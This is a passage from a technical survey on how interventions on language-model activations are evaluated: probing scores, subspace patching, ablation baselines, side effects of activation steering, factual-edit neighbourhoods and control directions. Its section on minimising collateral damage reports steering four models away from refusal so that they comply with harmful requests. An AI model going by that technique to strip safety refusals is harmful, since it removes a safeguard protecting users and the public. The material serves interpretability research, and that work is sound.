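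*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scores to newer models and a new method, HDMI. HDMI constructs its edit without a probe, by moving the activation in the direction that raises the logit of the wanted verb relative to that of the original verb. On the same kind of agreement sentences, it reached a reliability of 0.87 in Llama-3-8B and 0.89 in the small model Pythia-70M. AlterRep scored 0.77 and 0.49, and FGSM 0.42 and 0.61, so AlterRep was more reliable than FGSM in Llama but less reliable in Pythia. In Pythia, AlterRep was almost perfectly complete (0.995) but had a selectivity of 0.32, while FGSM barely disturbed the other noun (selectivity 0.996) but had a completeness of 0.44. The comparison included no erasing method, so it doesn't show whether the 2024 result about erasure holds in newer models.

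HDMI's high scores could also come from a change in which verb the model prefers. Khorasani and colleagues normally intervene at the final layer, where HDMI's direction is the difference between the output weights of the two verbs, so the edit is bound to change the preferred verb. The probe's reading of subject number changes too, but the model has no layers left that could use the new number. Because the edits were scored only with validation probes, we can't tell from the experiment whether the subject number changed or the model just came to prefer "lock".

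Selectivity has a similar weakness, because it covers only the properties that someone has trained a probe for. In a set of grammar tests, Khorasani and colleagues used the most recent preposition as the property that edits should leave unchanged. All four methods scored a perfect 1.00 in both models on the gender agreement test, which uses prompts such as "John walked because". That prompt contains no preposition. If the test's other prompts don't either, the probe had nothing to detect, and almost any edit would have passed.

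### Changing a country and leaving the language alone

A researcher can avoid probes by asking the model questions. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a test around things with several attributes, such as cities, which have a country, a language, a continent and a time zone. Suppose a method claims to have found the subspace that holds a city's country. The experimenter runs one prompt about Paris and one about Tokyo, and patches only that subspace:

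h′ = Πh(Tokyo) + (I − Π)h(Paris)

Here Π keeps the part of a vector that lies inside the subspace, and I − Π keeps the rest. A question about which country Paris is in should now get the answer "Japan", and a question about the city's language should still get "French". Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute whose answers change as intended, Iso is the share of other questions whose answers stay the same, and the overall score is the average of the two.

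The scores from 2024 are now of historical interest. An intervention that does nothing scores 50%, the average of a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1. In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, patching the whole vector scored 40.5% on entities that the methods had not seen in training, which is below this baseline. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace by gradient descent so that patching it produces the intended answers, scored 56.5%. A version also trained to preserve the answers that should stay the same scored 60.1%.

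No method easily separated country from language or latitude from longitude, though language could be separated from continent. All five methods that learned from labelled examples had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model's representation rather than from one method's training. Larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, much as stronger edits to BERT increased completeness and reduced selectivity.

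Newer benchmarks still use this test. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, finds that patching the whole vector fails to isolate the country in Gemma-2-2B, while DAS finds a meaningful signal in the middle layers. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, quote *MIB*'s score for DAS on the country variable as 57% averaged over layers and 67% at the best layer. They add a control needed to interpret these scores, a random subspace of the same size, which scores 50%. Half of the test questions ask about attributes that were not edited, so an edit with no effect still gets those right. If DAS left all of those answers unchanged at its best layer, its 67% means that it changed the country correctly in about a third of the cases where it should have.

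*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods on *MIB*'s task of locating variables. But Sutter and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough nonlinear mapping can match almost any proposed variable to a network. A successful patch would then reveal more about the mapping than about the network. Because of this argument, Muratore and Mathis use only linear subspaces.

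### Editing a state that the model goes on to use

Stronger evidence that an edit changed a variable comes from computations that use the variable later. The experiment of Shih and colleagues, in which a model tracks a state through a series of moves, provides this, because its rules are known exactly. To flip the hidden bit of a written state, they compared the average residual stream in states that differ only in the bit, and derived from these differences a subspace of rank 16, meaning that it has 16 independent directions, out of 3,584 dimensions. The edit then shifts the activation at the written state inside that subspace:

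h′ = h + Π(μ(s′) − μ(s))

where μ(s) is the average activation in the current state and μ(s′) the average in the state with the bit flipped.

The edit succeeded on 80% of items in one version of the task and 91% in the other, counting only items where the original and edited states lead to different next bits. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or outside the identified subspace, succeeded about 2% of the time, because the model continued from the state it had written. One direction was enough for the full effect in the first version, and two in the second.

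These percentages alone don't rule out that the edit pushes the model towards a particular answer. The move-swap control tests for this by holding the edited state fixed and changing the next move. Suppose the edited bit is 1, and one possible move leaves it alone while another flips it. A model that computes from the edited state should write 1 after the first move and 0 after the second, whereas a model that the edit has merely pushed towards "1" should write 1 both times. Shih and colleagues found that the next bit matched the move actually given more often than it matched the alternative, by 57 percentage points in one version and 68 in the other.

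The experimenters also pasted in an activation from a real run that had passed through the edited state but continued to a different next bit. If the activation carried that bit along with the state, the model should have repeated it. Instead, the model followed the current move on 80% and 90% of items in the two versions of the task. The main result held in a second model, Mistral-7B, at 93% and 94%. The result was less robust when the model wrote all the earlier states itself. The next step then followed the edit on 90% of items in the second version but only 66% in the first, below the 70% threshold they had set in advance.

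In the same experiment, a probe could read the hidden bit from the activations with perfect accuracy in every model, including those that had never learned to write down intermediate states, because the bit is part of the written text. Editing the bit in those models left their next step at chance, so a completeness score from a probe could be just as high in a model that doesn't use the variable. Two interventions that produce the same behaviour also may not have changed the same variable. A steering vector produced the intended next state on 64% of held-out items, but at most 13% of its squared length lay inside the subspace that the successful edit used.

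### Activations that the network never produces

Even an edit that passes a behavioural test may have put the network in a state that no input would cause. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such states divergent representations in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Ordinary patching can produce them even though every number comes from a real run. Suppose a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius 1, and one input gives (1, 0) while another gives (0, 1). Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that some such combination falls outside the natural activations unless those activations fill a box whose sides line up with the patched coordinates. They also tested three methods in trained models, including DAS, and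 found each time that the distance between natural and altered activations was greater than the distance between two samples of natural ones.

Often this does no harm. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output is the same as before. The danger is that the unnatural part switches on something that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues constructed a network with three units that read four activations:

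- u₁ = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if the units add up to more than 0, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural inputs. To change the output from B to A, the experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), as with a steering vector.

| Activations | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
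|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits produce the intended output. But the network classifies the edited input (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) as A only because of u₃, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher could wrongly conclude from this result that u₃ helps the network recognise class A.

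The damage may also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. On natural inputs, the network never chooses C while this value is below 1. After the edit that switches on u₃, it chooses C once the value passes 0.75. Tests that used only context values below 0.75 would not reveal this change.

One remedy is to learn the subspace with a penalty on the difference between patched and natural activations. Grant and colleagues compare each patched activation with the average of natural activations that have the intended variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In artificial tasks, subspaces learned this way also worked better on cases outside their training data. Grant and colleagues stress that this lowers the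 risk of switching on an inactive pathway but doesn't remove it.

### The dispute over subspace patching

An inactive pathway is also the problem in the case Makelov and colleagues constructed against subspace patching. To illustrate, suppose a network has three activations, a, b and c. Both a and c copy a variable x, which is +1 or −1, while b is always 0. The output is 2b + c, so it doesn't depend on a, and in normal runs it equals x because of c alone.

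An experimenter, unaware of this, patches the direction midway between a and b from a run with x = +1 into a run with x = −1. The activations (a, b, c) change from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1), and the output changes from −1 to +1, as if x had flipped. The direction seems to carry x, but c, the activation that actually carries x to the output, hasn't changed. The patch used the information in a, which the network ignores, to switch on b, which the network never uses. Patching both a and b in full gives (1, 0, −1) and leaves the output at −1. In this example the larger patch exposes the error because it copies b's natural value of 0 along with a.

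Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an "illusion" is too broad, because it also covers sensible explanations. They attributed the cases that Makelov and colleagues reported in trained models to how that team had trained and evaluated its subspaces. The harmless cases from Grant and colleagues give the reply some support, because they show that a learned direction can contain a part that later layers ignore and still carry the variable. The main question is whether the part that later layers do use is inactive in normal runs. In the example it is, because b is always 0. In a trained network a direction may vary a little on ordinary inputs, so the experimenter has to measure whether the patch moves it further than those inputs do. Muratore and Mathis, whose own method patches subspaces, accept that a correct answer after a patch doesn't guarantee that the subspace holds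 the variable it is named after.

### Zero, mean or resampled

Ablation raises the same problems in a simpler form, because the experimenter has to replace the removed value with another. In an invented example, a component outputs 4 when the subject is plural and 2 when it is singular. Later layers produce a plural verb if the value is above 3 and a singular verb if it is below 3, and give both equal probability at exactly 3. Another unit is active whenever the value exceeds 1, which signals that the sentence has a subject. A probe for subject number also uses a threshold of 3. The experimenter ablates the component on a sentence with a plural subject.

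| Replacement | New value | Probability of "plural" | Completeness as erasure | Unit for "has a subject" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 0 | Active |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | Inactive |
| Mean | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | Active |
| Resampled | 2 or 4 | 0 or 1 | 0 | Active |

Zero ablation here sets the subject's number to singular instead of erasing it, and it also switches off the other unit. The model then always produces the wrong verb for plural sentences, so the component looks essential. For singular sentences the verb stays correct, and an experimenter who tested only those would conclude that the component has nothing to do with verbs.

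Mean ablation leaves the model undecided between a singular and a plural verb, and gets a perfect score for completeness of erasure. Resampling from a balanced set of sentences makes the model choose confidently, and wrongly half of the time. Its completeness score is 0 because the probe assigns a probability of 1 to either singular or plural on every run. But the resampled value contains no information about the original subject, which is what most people would mean by erasure. The formula requires the probe to be undecided on each run, and resampling achieves that only on average over many runs.

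The component never outputs 0 or 3 in normal operation, so zero and mean ablation both create divergent representations. Resampling uses only values that occur, but the rest of the network's activations still come from the original sentence. If another component also encodes that the subject is plural, a resampled 2 produces a combination of activations that no sentence would. Patching (1, 0) and (0, 1) together can produce a point outside the circle for the same reason.

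## Side effects on other behaviour

Users see only a model's outputs, so the most direct test for side effects is to intervene and then score the outputs on behaviours the intervention was not meant to change. Researchers have done this most systematically for steering.

### A matrix of cross-effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and scored every answer on 67 behaviours. The models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours include general habits such as giving minimal answers, and others that matter mainly in coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing or safety. The results form a matrix in which row i and column j hold the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j. Filling in one row took six steps:

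1. Compute a steering vector for a middle layer from about 50 pairs of prompts that express and suppress behaviour i.
2. Find the widest range of strengths, positive and negative, at which the model still writes normal text. Perplexity may rise by at most 20%, and the text may not become too repetitive.
3. Choose five evenly spaced strengths in that range. At each one, have the model answer 96 prompts four times.
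4. Have a separate judge model, Gemma-4-31B, score each answer from 1 to 4 on every behaviour.
5. For each prompt and each behaviour j, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength changes.
6. Average the 96 slopes and test whether the average differs from zero.

The slope for one prompt is

β = Σ (α − ᾱ) s(α) / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

where α is the strength, ᾱ the average strength and s(α) the judge's score. Suppose that the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and that the scores for giving examples are 3.0, 2.8, 2.5, 2.3 and 1.9. The slope is −2.7/10 = −0.27. Multiplied by the width of the range, 4, it gives a total change of about −1.1 points. The multiplication is necessary because some vectors tolerate much stronger steering than others.

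Ong and colleagues tested 3,432 entries of the matrix for each Gemma model. At the usual 5% threshold, about 170 of them would look like side effects even if steering had none. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which requires stronger evidence so that false alarms should make up no more than about 5% of the entries it accepts. They also excluded the rows for vectors that failed to change the behaviour they were meant to change, which left 52, 52 and 47 rows in the three models.

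Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Some effects were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points. In a small control experiment, random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength.

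A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Steering tends to make answers either more elaborate, with more initiative, examples and background, or more terse. A vector that makes answers more elaborate will therefore change many of the 67 scores at once. Answer length alone explains at most 19% of the variation. The judge's scoring rules don't seem to create the pattern either, because the strongest pattern in unsteered answers explains only 9% to 10% of the variance. However, this pattern doesn't account for most of the change in roughly half of the individual side effects.

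The scores depend on the judge model's accuracy. A second judge model from another family agreed closely with the first on the answers that both scored (rank correlation 0.93). Agreement with people is less certain. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the correlation between the two rankings reached the team's standard of 0.70 for only four behaviours.

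A straight-line fit also misses damage that occurs in both directions. If pushing either way makes answers less accurate, the two effects cancel and the slope is near zero. Ong and colleagues found only mild curvature, but they had already excluded strengths that produced degenerate text. The matrix is therefore better at detecting changes in style and emphasis than at detecting general damage.

### Why similar directions are a poor guide

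Predicting side effects by comparing steering vectors would take much less work than measuring them. The usual measure of similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If the vectors for two behaviours are similar, steering towards either might increase both.

Side effects between two behaviours can differ depending on which one is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26%. Cosine similarity, like any symmetric measure, gives the same value whichever vector comes first, so it can't predict that one effect will be positive and the other negative.

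An invented example with two-dimensional activations shows how the asymmetry can arise. For each behaviour, let v be the vector that the experimenter adds and r the direction along which later layers read the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steering vector v | Readout direction r |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.5, 1) |

Adding a behaviour's own steering vector raises its readout, by 1 for A and 1.1 for B. Steering towards A also raises B's readout, by (1, 0) · (0.5, 1) = 0.5, but steering towards B lowers A's, because (0.6, 0.8) · (1, −1) = −0.2. The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is 0.6 in both cases, and it does not depend on the readout directions, which may differ from the steering vectors.

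In the three models, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects on behaviours left out of the fit. The best of five variants reached 23%, but which variant was best depended on the model, so choosing it required measuring the matrix first. *How Far Can You Steer?* found a similarly weak relation for seven behaviours in four models, one of them also a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed side effects there, but only 0.04 with their sizes.

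Some researchers check the safety of a new steering vector by comparing it with the direction for refusal, and take a low similarity as a sign that steering won't weaken refusal. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and the measured effect on refusal in any of the three models they tested.

### Forecasts from unsteered runs

The same team built a forecast that treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. From 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, they fitted a matrix W that predicts the activation at a later layer from the activation at the steering layer. They also trained a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

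M(i, j) = (W v(i)) · r(j)

W estimates what the added vector becomes after several layers, and the probe estimates how that change affects the behaviour. Swapping i and j gives a different number, as in the example above, where W leaves vectors unchanged.

To test the forecast, the researchers hid all measurements for one behaviour at a time and compared the predicted order of its side effects with the measured order. The forecast's rank correlation was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Because of measurement noise, even a perfect forecast would reach only about 0.79 to 0.91. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise reliably.

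Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity got 66% to 75% right on its own largest predictions, and the difference from the forecast was too small to be statistically clear in any model. The forecast's more certain advantages are that it ranks the effects better and covers behaviours for which nobody has a working steering vector.

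The size of a side effect depends mostly on the affected behaviour, since some scores move easily whatever the experimenter steers. Ranking behaviours by how much they had moved under other vectors identified the largest effects better than the forecast did, but the ranking requires steering experiments. Forecasts this accurate can help a researcher decide what to test first, but they aren't reliable enough to replace the tests.

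### Target effect against general ability

To measure general damage, *How Far Can You Steer?* plots the gain in the target behaviour against the loss on ability tests as steering gets stronger. The study covers four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. For each behaviour and each direction of steering, it picks the strength that gives the largest target effect while keeping the loss within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The limit applies to losses on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge, science and common sense.

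Under the rule, a strength qualifies only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval stays within the budget on all three tests. If accuracy falls by an estimated 1.5 points but the fall could plausibly be as large as 2.8, the strength meets the 3-point budget but not the 1-point budget. If no strength qualifies, the strength is set to zero. The chosen strength is then tested on new questions, where it must again produce the target effect and stay within the budget.

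| Loss budget | Nonzero strength chosen, out of 56 cases | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (77%) |

With the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 chosen strengths still changed the target behaviour on new questions, so nearly all the failures came from the ability tests. Some of those failures may be due to statistical uncertainty rather than real damage, because a loss of one point is hard to rule out with 1,200 to 1,500 questions.

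The 3-point budget limited damage only on the measures it covered. At the strengths chosen for this budget, scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. The mathematics result is rough because it rests on 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Some steered answers from Llama 3.1 also ran past 4,096 tokens without ending, which multiple-choice tests can't detect.

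Losses can be much larger when nobody limits them. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, a version of *What Can We Actually Steer?*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 personas, traits and styles. A judge model rated the coherence of the steered answers at 49 out of 100, against about 88 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt. Relevance to the question was 44, against 79 and 82 for prompting in two models. These averages cover all trials, so they may include steering strengths that nobody would choose in practice. As steering grew stronger, coherence and relevance fell steadily, while the target trait became more pronounced up to a point and then faded.

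### Choosing the least disruptive change

Many different activations have the same component along a steering direction, so an experimenter can look for the one that disturbs everything else least. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turned this into an optimisation problem and named their method COAST. (It has no connection with the robot-control method of the same name.) They scale the original activation h and the steering direction d to length 1. COAST then searches for a new activation x, also of length 1, that has a chosen cosine similarity with d and minimises

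damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Here Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. It penalizes changes more heavily along directions in which the model's activations are usually large, on the assumption that the model uses those directions most.

Suppose h = (0.6, 0.8, 0), d = (0, 0, 1), and x must have a similarity of 0.6 with d. Squared changes along the first axis count nine times as much towards the damage as those along the other two. Rotating h straight towards d gives (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), with a damage of 9 × 0.12² + 0.16² + 0.6² ≈ 0.52. The point (0.57, 0.56, 0.6) meets the same requirement with a damage of about 0.43, because it barely changes the heavily weighted first component and changes the second one more.

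Nguyen and colleagues steered four models away from refusal and counted how often they complied with harmful requests. At equal success, COAST kept accuracy on general tests up to 20% higher than plain vector addition did. COAST and Slerp, the straight rotation in the example, differed in average accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points in any model, and each was ahead in two of the four. Slerp also keeps the activation's length fixed, so most of COAST's gain over plain addition probably comes from that and not from the choice of Σ.

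In one model, the damage score also had correlations with accuracy stronger than −0.9 on all six tests. But the comparison mixed weak and strong steering. Stronger steering raises the damage score and lowers accuracy, so even a crude measure of distance would probably correlate strongly with accuracy.

### Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

A steering vector built from pairs of prompts may combine several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to separate them. As *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sets out, it converts an activation x into a longer list of numbers a, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from the list:

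a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Each entry of a is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the feature's direction. To steer with a feature, the experimenter adds its direction to the residual stream. Experimenters hope that each feature stands for one concept and that steering with it will have few side effects.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested 300 features in each of four models. For each feature steered, Duan counted how many of a fixed set of features in a second autoencoder, at a later layer, changed by more than 0.05. The collateral count is the average of this number over many texts. A weak intervention usually has a low count because it does little, so Duan divided the count by the size of the change in the output logits. Suppose steering one feature changes 30 later features and shifts the logits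 by 10, while steering another changes 12 and shifts them by 2. The second has the lower count but twice the collateral per effect, 6 against 3.

Duan then tried to predict which features would steer cleanly, using statistics available before steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to other features' directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, features that he predicted to be clean had a collateral per effect of 0.21, against 0.28 for those he predicted to be messy. The difference was in the same direction in GPT-2 small (3.5 against 4.0) and Gemma-2-2B, though very small in the latter, and was not statistically clear in Pythia-70M. The most useful statistic also varied between models, so a rule learned on one may not work on another.

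A collateral count doesn't distinguish unwanted changes from necessary ones. If steering with a feature for Paris also activates a later feature for France, that may be how the intervention produces the intended answer. The count works best for comparing features within one model, and a high value is a reason to check the model's behaviour.

### Facts near an edited fact

The traditional test of a weight edit is whether facts close to the edited one remain unchanged. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP matrix, and CounterFact, a test set with 21,919 false statements to insert. If the inserted statement is that the Louvre is in Rome, the model is then prompted about other things that really are in Paris. The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts on which the model still gives "Paris" a higher probability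 than "Rome".

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, made the test stricter by stating the edited fact first. In their version, CounterFact+, a prompt might read "The Louvre is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in". These are the neighbourhood scores for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
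|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuned within a limit | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Edited with ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Edited with MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

MEMIT, which spreads the edit over several layers, had the best score of the three methods on the original test, but limited fine-tuning was best on the stricter one. Part of the drop in scores comes from the prompt itself, since the unedited model also did worse after reading a false statement. The much larger drops for ROME and MEMIT are side effects that the original test missed. In the formula for a simple weight edit, the edit affects inputs in proportion to their overlap with the vector for the edited subject. This may be why the original test missed the side effects, since a prompt that never mentions the Louvre may hardly trigger the edit.

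The neighbourhood score also ignores every word except the old answer and the new one. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in" from 0.90 to 0.40, raises "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.10, and raises "Vatican" from 0.01 to 0.43. The model still passes, because "Paris" is ahead of "Rome". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added the KL divergence between the original probabilities P and the edited ones P\*:

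KL = Σ P(w) ln [P(w) / P\*(w)]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 if nothing changes and about 0.66 in this example.

The GPT-J scores are out of date, but newer tests still take the broader approach. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports KL divergence and the share of the model's most likely words that remain among the most likely after an edit. *MedKIT* (2026), a test of medical knowledge, found that MEMIT and the newer method AlphaEdit still damaged neighbouring facts and general abilities, while methods that store new facts in added components left neighbouring facts largely intact. Testing a single edit can also understate the damage, because models forget previous edits and lose other abilities as edits accumulate, according to earlier findings summarised in *KLOD* (2026).

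### Thinner evidence on ablation

The closest counterpart for ablation is *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, by Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026). They searched six models for the attention heads that matter most to a skill, set the outputs of the top five to zero, and measured accuracy on that skill and on four general tests. Ablating the mathematics heads lowered GSM8K scores by 23 to 61 percentage points and the average on the general tests by at most 1.3. Ablating the code heads lowered code scores by 7 to 49 points and the general average by at most 3.7.

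By this measure ablation can be very selective, but the researchers had already excluded the heads whose ablation damaged many skills. They call these universal heads and report them separately. Zeroing one of them in Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in code and 38 on the general tests. The finding of small side effects therefore applies to carefully chosen heads, not to ablation in general.

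*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) shows that the same kind of ablation can be selective in one model and not in another. It examines attention heads that copy exact tokens and heads that copy meanings. Ablating the exact-copying heads left a synonym task intact in Llama-2-7B but damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms in Pythia-6.9B. Pythia was trained on far less text, so its two kinds of copying may not have fully separated.

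Other ablation studies use a single broad measure. Qin and colleagues, who broke language models by zeroing a few MLP neurons, also zeroed the 1,000 most important attention neurons and saw only a mild rise in perplexity. But a model can lose a particular skill, such as arithmetic, and still predict ordinary text nearly as well as before. None of these studies measures the effects of many ablations on dozens of behaviours each, as the steering matrix does. A low side-effect score for an ablation may therefore reflect the small number of tests.

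### What is on the list

Every side-effect score depends on which behaviours the experimenter measures. In Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, Bair and colleagues found an attention head whose removal reduced scores on two multiple-choice knowledge tests to chance but left the average of three other general tests unchanged. A researcher who used only those three would have concluded that the ablation had no general side effects. Tests of factual edits have the same problem, because they usually cover only facts with an obvious connection to the edit. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) instead looks for damage among all the facts that a model answered correctly before the edit.

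The choice of behaviours to test can change which intervention appears to have more side effects. Suppose steering changes 15 of 30 style behaviours and 1 of 10 skills, while a weight edit changes 5 of the style behaviours and 6 of the skills. Tested on all 40, steering has more side effects, 16 against 11. If the test included only 6 of the style behaviours, of which steering changes 3 and the edit changes 1, steering would have 4 side effects and the edit would have 7.

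## Whether the effect depends on the chosen direction

A large enough change to a language model's activations, in any direction, will change what it writes. If a steering vector makes a model switch from English to Chinese, its direction may represent the choice of language, or any vector of that size may have caused the switch. To distinguish these explanations, researchers repeat the intervention at the same strength with control directions.

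*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) compares random vectors with a direction that separates English from Chinese activations. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, steering towards Chinese made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, while a random vector of the same length produced only 2.7%. Chinese prompts normally gave output that was 89% Chinese. Steering towards English reduced this to 0.1%, while a random vector reduced it to 86.6%. In some larger Qwen models, however, random vectors also moved the output substantially towards English. The effect of a steering vector should therefore be compared with that of random vectors in the same model, which may not be zero.

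### Control directions

The simplest control is a random direction, with each coordinate drawn independently from a bell curve. In a space with d dimensions, its cosine similarity with any fixed vector is typically about 1/√d in magnitude, or 0.014 for 5,000 dimensions, so it is almost perpendicular to the steering vector. It also points mostly along directions in which the model's activations hardly vary, so a steering vector can easily outperform it.

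Activations vary far more along some directions than others, so a more demanding control is a random mixture of the few directions with the most variation, found by principal component analysis (PCA). This mixture moves the activations in ways that ordinary inputs also do.

Shuffling the labels keeps even more of the original recipe. A steering vector is the average of the differences d(i) = h(x₊) − h(x₋) over many pairs of prompts. For the control, the experimenter tosses a coin for each pair and swaps its two labels on heads:

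u = average of ε(i) d(i), where each ε(i) is +1 or −1

The control computes directions from the same prompts in the same way, but with the labels randomly swapped within pairs. If the pairs contrast formal with informal text, some differences then point towards formality and others away from it. If a steering vector outperforms these control directions, its effect depends on the labels as well as the prompts.

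### Three ways to equalise strength

A control is fair only if it is as strong as the steering vector, and the result can depend on how the experimenter measures strength. Experimenters usually match vector length, but they can instead match KL divergence on text unrelated to the target behaviour, or the size of the effect on that behaviour.

Equal length doesn't mean equal disturbance of the output. To see why, suppose an intervention changes the logit of each token i by a small amount δ(i). The softmax formula gives the new probabilities:

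p′(i) = p(i) exp(δ(i)) / Σ p(j) exp(δ(j))

Putting these into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL = Σ p(i) ln [p(i) / p′(i)] = ln Σ p(j) exp(δ(j)) − Σ p(i) δ(i)

Let δ̄ = Σ p(i) δ(i) be the average change. For small changes, the logarithm is approximately δ̄ plus half the variance of δ. The two averages cancel, leaving

KL ≈ ½ Σ p(i) (δ(i) − δ̄)²

The disturbance therefore depends on how unevenly the logits change. Raising all of them by the same amount leaves the probabilities as they were.

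Now suppose that the intervention adds cv to the residual stream, where v has length 1. If g(i) is the gradient of logit i with respect to the activation at the site, then δ(i) ≈ c g(i)ᵀv. Substituting this gives

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

F = Σ p(i) (g(i) − ḡ)(g(i) − ḡ)ᵀ

where ḡ is the average gradient, weighted by p(i). F is called the Fisher information matrix, and vᵀFv measures how sensitive the output is to a push along v. Over a set of texts, the experimenter averages F. Two vectors of equal length disturb the output equally only if vᵀFv is the same for both.

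In an invented example, a steering vector v has a sensitivity vᵀFv of 1 and raises a formality score by 1 per unit of length. A control vector u has a sensitivity of 0.01 and raises the score by 0.25 per unit.

| Matched on | Length of v | Length of u | Effect of v | Effect of u | KL of v | KL of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
| KL divergence | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
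| Target effect | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.0128 |

The steering vector has four times the effect of the control when both have the same length. When they are scaled to the same KL divergence, the control has two and a half times the effect of the steering vector, and when they are scaled to the same effect, the control produces about a sixth of the KL divergence. While the approximations hold, these last two comparisons always rank the vectors the same way, because both depend only on the effect divided by √(vᵀFv).

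In real models, sensitivity is very uneven across directions. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed the matrix exactly for GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Sensitivity fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. In an approximate calculation for the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, sensitivity was concentrated in less than 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions, or about eight.

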